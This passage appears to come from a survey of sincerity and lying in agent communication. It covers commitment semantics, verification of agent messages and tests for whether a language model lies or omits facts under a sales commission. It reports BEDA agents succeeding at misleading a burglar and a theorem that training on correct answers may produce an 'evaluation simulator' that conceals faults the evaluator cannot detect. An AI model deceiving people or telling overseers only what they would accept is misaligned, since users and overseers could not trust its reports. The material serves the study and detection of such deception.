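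Often the buyer can't tell whether a seller who made a false claim was lying or mistaken, and has to judge how likely each is. Suppose that of every hundred sellers with a bad battery, ten haven't noticed and say it is sound, while thirty know and say the same. A seller caught in this falsehood is then a liar with probability three in four. Suppose also that five of the ten mistaken sellers later discover the fault and retract their claim unprompted, while only one of the thirty liars retracts unprompted. A seller who retracts was then honestly mistaken with probability five in six. An agent that lowered its trust equally whether the seller was caught or retracted would ignore this evidence and give mistaken speakers a reason not to retract.

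If the seller is an expert, the buyer is more certain that the seller would have noticed a bad battery, so a false statement about it looks more like a lie.

How far the loss of trust should spread also depends on its cause. An error about batteries gives the hearer reason to doubt the seller's other technical judgements, while a lie told to make a sale casts doubt on anything else the seller says to make one. In both logics, however, the hearer loses trust only about φ and whatever is logically tied to it. Lorini and colleagues' policies don't lower trust, because announcements change only the hearer's beliefs. The hearer therefore trusts a source it has caught lying as much as before, until something outside the logic changes that trust.

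Finally, a hearer that loses trust should reconsider what it already believes on the speaker's word. If the buyer learns that the seller made up the service, the buyer should consider w2 and w4 possible again. In van Ditmarsch's basic model this can't happen, because the message removed the buyer's links to those worlds and the model keeps no record of why. He raises the possibility of adding histories that count an agent's past lies. To undo the effects of a lie, the hearer would also need to record which message each belief came from.

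## Checking sincerity in working dialogue agents

The definitions above all refer to what a speaker believes or aims at, but the agent it addresses sees only its messages. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) argues that beliefs and intentions are therefore a poor basis for a public standard. Agents in an open system come from different designers and serve different owners, so someone must be able to determine whether an agent complies with the standard. Mental states, he writes, "cannot be verified without access to the internal construction of the agents". He adds that even access would not be enough, because existing theories did not identify a unique set of beliefs and intentions for a given program.

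Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, treats the problem as program verification. If a standard requires the sender of an inform message to believe its content, checking compliance means proving that the sender's program meets this requirement. Wooldridge thought such a proof was impossible for FIPA's standard at the time, because nobody understood how to attribute the kind of beliefs and intentions FIPA uses to programs. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, calls a semantics verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it. There is one reply to Wooldridge's objection for observers who can read the program and another for those who see only messages.

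### Reading the program

Wooldridge's own solution replaces belief with knowledge, which he defines by the states of a program. A state consists of the point the program has reached in its code and the contents of its memory. In a given state, the program knows φ if φ is true whenever the program is in that state. The program may send an inform message only if it knows the message's content in this sense.

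Suppose the seller's program tests the battery and reaches the line that sends "the battery is sound" only after a high reading. If the meter is never wrong, the battery is sound whenever the program is at that line, so the program knows the battery is sound even without a variable that records it. With the program and a model of the meter, a verifier can translate the whole system into temporal logic and prove that the program sends the message only when it knows the battery is sound.

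The drawback is that knowledge in this sense is always true. If the meter sometimes gives a high reading for a bad battery, the program fails the check even though it reports exactly what its evidence supports. The check therefore tests competence as well as sincerity, so a seller fails it whether it is lying or mistaken.

*Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) gives each agent an explicit store of beliefs, desires and intentions, which allows an agent to hold false beliefs. In the paper's programming language, MABLE, an agent can also have beliefs about another agent's intentions. The developer adds claims about how the system should behave, and the compiler translates the program and the claims for SPIN, a model checker that tests whether the claims hold in every possible run. One such claim could be the belief form of sincerity: at every moment,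 if a intends b to believe p, then a believes p.

Developers also define each message type in a separate file, by a condition for sending it and an effect on the receiver. In an example from Wooldridge and colleagues, an agent may send an inform message whatever it believes. The effect is B_b I_a B_b φ, meaning that the receiver believes the sender intends it to believe φ. A developer who wanted sincere agents could make B_a φ the sending condition, so that an agent would wait until it believed φ before sending the message. Huget and Wooldridge (2004) used a variant of MABLE to check whether agents implement the semantics of their messages correctly.

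SPIN needs a finite, closed system. A MABLE program takes no outside input while it runs, so the developer must write the buyer as another agent, and the proof covers only buyers that behave as written. The stores may also not show why the program acts as it does. A seller's program that picks its remarks by how often past buyers paid after hearing them may learn to mention the service and omit the battery without recording an intention to mislead. It would then pass the check.

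### Public commitments instead of beliefs

A buyer rarely gets to read the seller's program. As Icard and colleagues note, the fact that outsiders cannot verify FIPA's sincerity condition prompted other researchers to define messages by social commitments or by publicly established information. In Singh's version, a commitment has a debtor, a creditor and a group within which it holds. Let Com_ab φ mean "a is committed to b that φ". When a informs b that φ, it takes on three commitments:

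- Com_ab φ: a is committed to b that φ is true.
- Com_ab B_a φ: a is committed to b that a believes φ.
- a is committed to the group that if a tells b φ, then φ is true. Singh reads this as a claim to have reason to know φ.

The third commitment is to Demolombe's validity, C_ab φ → φ. A speaker takes on these commitments regardless of what it believes, just as raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid regardless of what the bidder intended. An observer can record the commitments and check them as evidence arrives.

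The second commitment is still hard to check. A speaker may reveal that it is insincere by contradicting itself, but Singh concedes that agents in open systems cannot safely determine whether another agent is sincere. The next table shows what a buyer can prove after a mechanic has tested the battery and the garage has confirmed the service.

| What the seller does | Commitment that the statement is true | Commitment that the seller believes it | What the buyer can prove |
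|---|---|---|---|
| Says a bad battery is sound, knowing it is bad | broken | broken | a false statement |
| Says a bad battery is sound, by mistake | broken | kept | a false statement |
| Says a sound battery is sound, thinking it is bad | kept | broken | nothing |
| Says only that the car was serviced | kept | kept | nothing |
| Says nothing | none made | none made | nothing |

The fourth seller tells a half-truth but breaks no commitment, because it never states the rule that the buyer relies on. An agent can therefore keep all its public commitments and still mislead everyone it deals with.

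A market could close part of this gap by also requiring sellers to commit to reporting the battery if it is bad. This is Demolombe's completeness, φ → C_ab φ, and a mechanic's test is enough to show a breach. But it makes sellers answerable for faults they did not know about, and the market has to list in advance the facts that sellers must report. Commitments work well for deciding who should pay for a false statement, but less well for deciding whom to trust next time, because the buyer still can't tell a lie from a mistake.

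### Agents that plan what to make others believe

Inspection is easier if an agent chooses its messages by reasoning explicitly about beliefs and goals. Lorini proposes a research programme for building such agents. Each would have a goal for the conversation and a model of the other party's beliefs, preferences and emotions, and would look for messages likely to achieve the goal. In his example, an agent called Rob wants Ann to stop driving to work. If Rob thinks Ann cares mainly about money, it tells her that driving costs much more than cycling.

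The computation is feasible, at least for one agent talking to one person. Lorini cites a logic for this case in which checking whether a formula can be true is NP-complete, as in ordinary propositional logic. Planning what to say is probably harder, since it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, roughly as hard as finding a choice that works in every possible case. Lorini still expects existing satisfiability solvers to handle it.

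Rules against lying and deceiving would be written in the same language as the agent's goals, so the planner could discard any message that broke them. Ann could also ask Rob why it mentioned the mild weather, and Rob could sincerely answer that it wants her to cycle. An inspector could read the goal G_a B_b φ in the planner's input instead of inferring it from Rob's behaviour.

Lorini's three open challenges are learning what the other party thinks, combining norms with planning while keeping the computation manageable, and adding explanations. He suggests that the logical part could write prompts for a language model or check the conversation for breaches of the norms. Such a check would require translating the model's sentences into formulas, and it would miss half-truths if the translation captured only the sentences' literal content.

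Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BEDA*, built a simpler combination of belief estimates and a language model. BEDA starts with a fixed list of facts that may be true or false. Trained classifiers estimate which of them are true and which the other party knows. The system then selects a fact, and an unmodified language model writes a message based on it. Let P_a(φ) be the probability that a gives to φ, K_b φ mean "b knows φ", and ε be a small margin of error. The system selects facts for two kinds of act:

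- Alignment: P_a(φ) ≥ 1 − ε and P_a(K_b φ) ≥ 1 − ε
- Adversarial: P_a(φ) ≥ 1 − ε and P_a(¬K_b φ) ≥ 1 − ε

Both require the speaker to be nearly certain of φ, which is a probabilistic version of message sincerity. In an adversarial act, the speaker also thinks that the hearer does not know φ. But speakers usually think this when they share honest news too, and FIPA's inform has a similar condition. The formula does not include an intention to mislead, so whether the act is hostile depends on the speaker's goal.

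Li and colleagues tested BEDA on three tasks. In the first, a keeper succeeds by misleading a burglar into choosing the wrong container. In the second, two agents try to identify a friend they have in common. In the third, two campsite neighbours negotiate over supplies. The baselines were a version with random belief estimates and the same language models without any estimates. Those models were tested with and without prompts for step-by-step reasoning or self-reflection. For the second and third tasks, Li and colleagues also compared BEDA with MindDial, an earlier system that gives the model all the belief estimates rather than a selection.

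The following table gives success rates for some of the models, in per cent.

| Task | Language model | No belief estimates | Random estimates | BEDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislead the burglar | GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7 | 59.3 | 73.3 |
| Mislead the burglar | LLaMA2 (13B) | 46.6 | 43.7 | 51.6 |
| Mislead the burglar | Qwen2.5 (14B) | 80.2 | 80.9 | 92.7 |
| Find the mutual friend | GPT-3.5 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 41.1 |
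| Find the mutual friend | GPT-4 | 75.0 | 75.1 | 82.5 |
| Find the mutual friend | Qwen2.5 (7B) | 33.3 | 15.9 | 31.9 |

On all seven models, BEDA misled the burglar more often than every baseline. Its gain over the same model without belief estimates ranged from 5.0 to 20.6 points. On the friend task, it improved results for four of the five models, with an average gain of 9.3 points across all five. MindDial reached only 24.3% with GPT-3.5 and 76.0% with GPT-4. In the negotiation, BEDA reached agreement about as often as other methods, and its agreements had the highest average value.

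The burglar task shows that a sincerity condition on the selected fact does little to prevent deception. In one published dialogue, the keeper wants to hide that a watch is in a resin container. The keeper calls that container suspicious because of the noises coming from it, and says the watch may still be in the other one. The first remark resembles a half-truth, while the second suggests something the keeper knows is false. BEDA's condition applies only to the fact it selects, not to the rest of what the language model writes. Li and colleagues count a success whenever the burglar chooses wrongly, so their success rates do not distinguish half-truths from lies.

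### Testing what a language model believes

A language model on its own has no list of beliefs to inspect. One substitute for B_a φ is the answer the model gives when nothing is at stake. For the car sale, a test could go as follows:

1. Give the model notes on the car and ask several times, in different words, whether the battery is sound.
2. In a new conversation, give it the same notes and a reason to mislead, such as a commission on the sale. Have a buyer ask about the battery.
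3. Compare what it tells the buyer with its earlier answers.

If the neutral answers agree, the tester treats them as the model's belief, and a statement to the buyer that contradicts them is probably a lie. If the neutral answers vary, the model may have no settled view, and a confident statement to the buyer looks more like bullshit. The tester doesn't need to know the battery's true state to make these judgments. Comparing the neutral answers with the truth would measure the model's competence instead.

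A tester can also try to plant the belief, as the Trilemma experiments did by letting agents read their employees' private messages. The tester then knows what information the model had, but not whether the model believed it.

The main weakness of the neutral question is that the answer is also a message, so using it as evidence of belief assumes that the model is sincere when nothing is at stake. A model that has learned to reassure people about cars might say "sound" in both conversations and pass. Pressure can also change the belief, as may have happened to the Trilemma agents that argued away their doubts. Repeating the neutral question after the sale might reveal such a change, though the model might repeat what it said during the sale only to stay consistent.

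This comparison can't detect an omission, because a model that leaves out a fact makes no statement about it to compare. A tester can instead compare how often the model discloses the fact with and without an incentive to hide it. Suppose a model mentions the bad battery unprompted in 90 of 100 conversations when it has no stake in the sale, but in only 40 of 100 when it earns a commission. If nothing else differs, the incentive accounts for about 50 more omissions per 100 conversations. Ignorance is an unlikely explanation if the model still identifies the fault when asked neutrally. But the test doesn't show which omissions the incentive caused, or whether the model intended to keep the buyer from knowing.

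### Why rewarding correct answers may not produce honesty

Developers might hope to avoid the problem by rewarding correct answers until a model reliably reports what it believes. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that this can fail even if every reward is correct. "Latent" here means that the people asking the question cannot observe the answer. They represent the world by a causal model, which describes how variables influence one another, and the agent's beliefs by a second model. For a question about a variable Y:

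- The answer y is *truthful* if Y = y.
- The answer y is *honest* if, given what the agent observes and believes, no other value of Y is more probable.

An agent is truthful or honest if all its answers are, including its answers in circumstances that did not occur in training.

This notion of honesty is weaker than message sincerity. An agent that thinks the battery is sound with 51% probability can honestly answer "sound", although B_a p is false because the agent still considers a bad battery possible. The definition also covers only answers to questions, so an honest agent need not volunteer anything.

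Friedl and colleagues first show that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information is truthful whenever it is honest. Rewarding true answers therefore looks promising. The argument that it may still fail is roughly this:

1. An evaluator rewards an answer if it matches the evaluator's own best guess about Y.
2. During training, the evaluator's best guess is always correct.
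3. An honest agent that is capable enough gets the maximum reward. So does an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator would think is true.
4. In some circumstances outside training, the evaluator would be wrong, and there the two agents can give different answers.
5. If the training method is indifferent between agents that perform optimally in training, it may produce the simulator.

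In their example, a human engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes during training. Later, the agent has to judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An honest agent reports the faults it finds, while the simulator reports that the code is correct, because the engineer would think so.

A second theorem covers evaluators that make mistakes during training. If an agent can learn to predict the mistakes, then every agent that performs optimally under the training objective in all circumstances is an evaluation simulator and is therefore dishonest.

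The proofs assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, that each question refers unambiguously to one of those variables, that the agent makes no errors about what it directly observes, and that the evaluator has a correct model of how the world works. These assumptions mostly make the developers' task easier, so the result does not depend on the agent or evaluator being especially confused.

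The most important assumption is that the training method is indifferent between agents that perform equally well. A real method may favour some of these agents over others, and it might favour honest ones. The theorem shows only that an indifferent method may produce a simulator, not how likely that is. It also does not rule out methods that use evidence from inside the model. Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, but leave it to future work.

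Belief tests can also fail on the simulator. Suppose it has detected a battery fault that no mechanic would find. It may tell both a neutral tester and the buyer that the battery is sound, because both would accept that answer. The two answers match, so the simulator passes the test even though it believes the battery is bad.

### Measuring goals and nested beliefs

The definitions of withholding and concealment depend on the goal operator and the nested operators, which are the hardest to measure. A conversation log records what an agent said, and neutral questions give some evidence of what it believes about the battery. But a seller who says nothing about the battery may not care whether the buyer finds out, may think the buyer already knows, or may intend the buyer to remain ignorant. The log can be the same in all three cases, although only the third meets the definition of withholding.

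A tester can try to distinguish a seller that intends the buyer's ignorance from one that doesn't care about it by giving each a chance to affect what the buyer learns. Suppose the buyer proposes to have a mechanic check the battery. The first seller has a reason to discourage this that the second lacks. The tester should repeat the trial with a sound battery, because a seller might discourage any inspection that delays the sale. If a seller discourages the inspection only when the battery is bad, that is good evidence that it aims to affect the buyer's beliefs. The test may still not show whether the seller wants the buyer to be undecided or mistaken, since discouraging the inspection serves both goals.

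To identify the seller that thinks the buyer already knows the battery is bad (¬p), the tester needs evidence about B_a B_b ¬p. BEDA gives some reason for optimism about estimating what another party believes. Its classifiers were about 89% accurate on the burglar task and 90% on the friend task, but only 74% on the negotiation, where they had more possible beliefs to choose from. They also had a fixed list of facts and training dialogues labelled with the right answers, which a tester of ordinary conversations would lack. And because the classifiers are separate from the language model, their accuracy doesn't show what the model itself thinks the hearer believes.

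Errors in these measurements compound. Suppose a tester correctly identifies the seller's belief about the battery in 90% of cases, its belief about the buyer in 80%, and its goal in 70%. If the errors are independent, the tester gets all three right in only about half the cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.50). To check a statement about the battery for message sincerity, the tester needs only the seller's belief about the battery.
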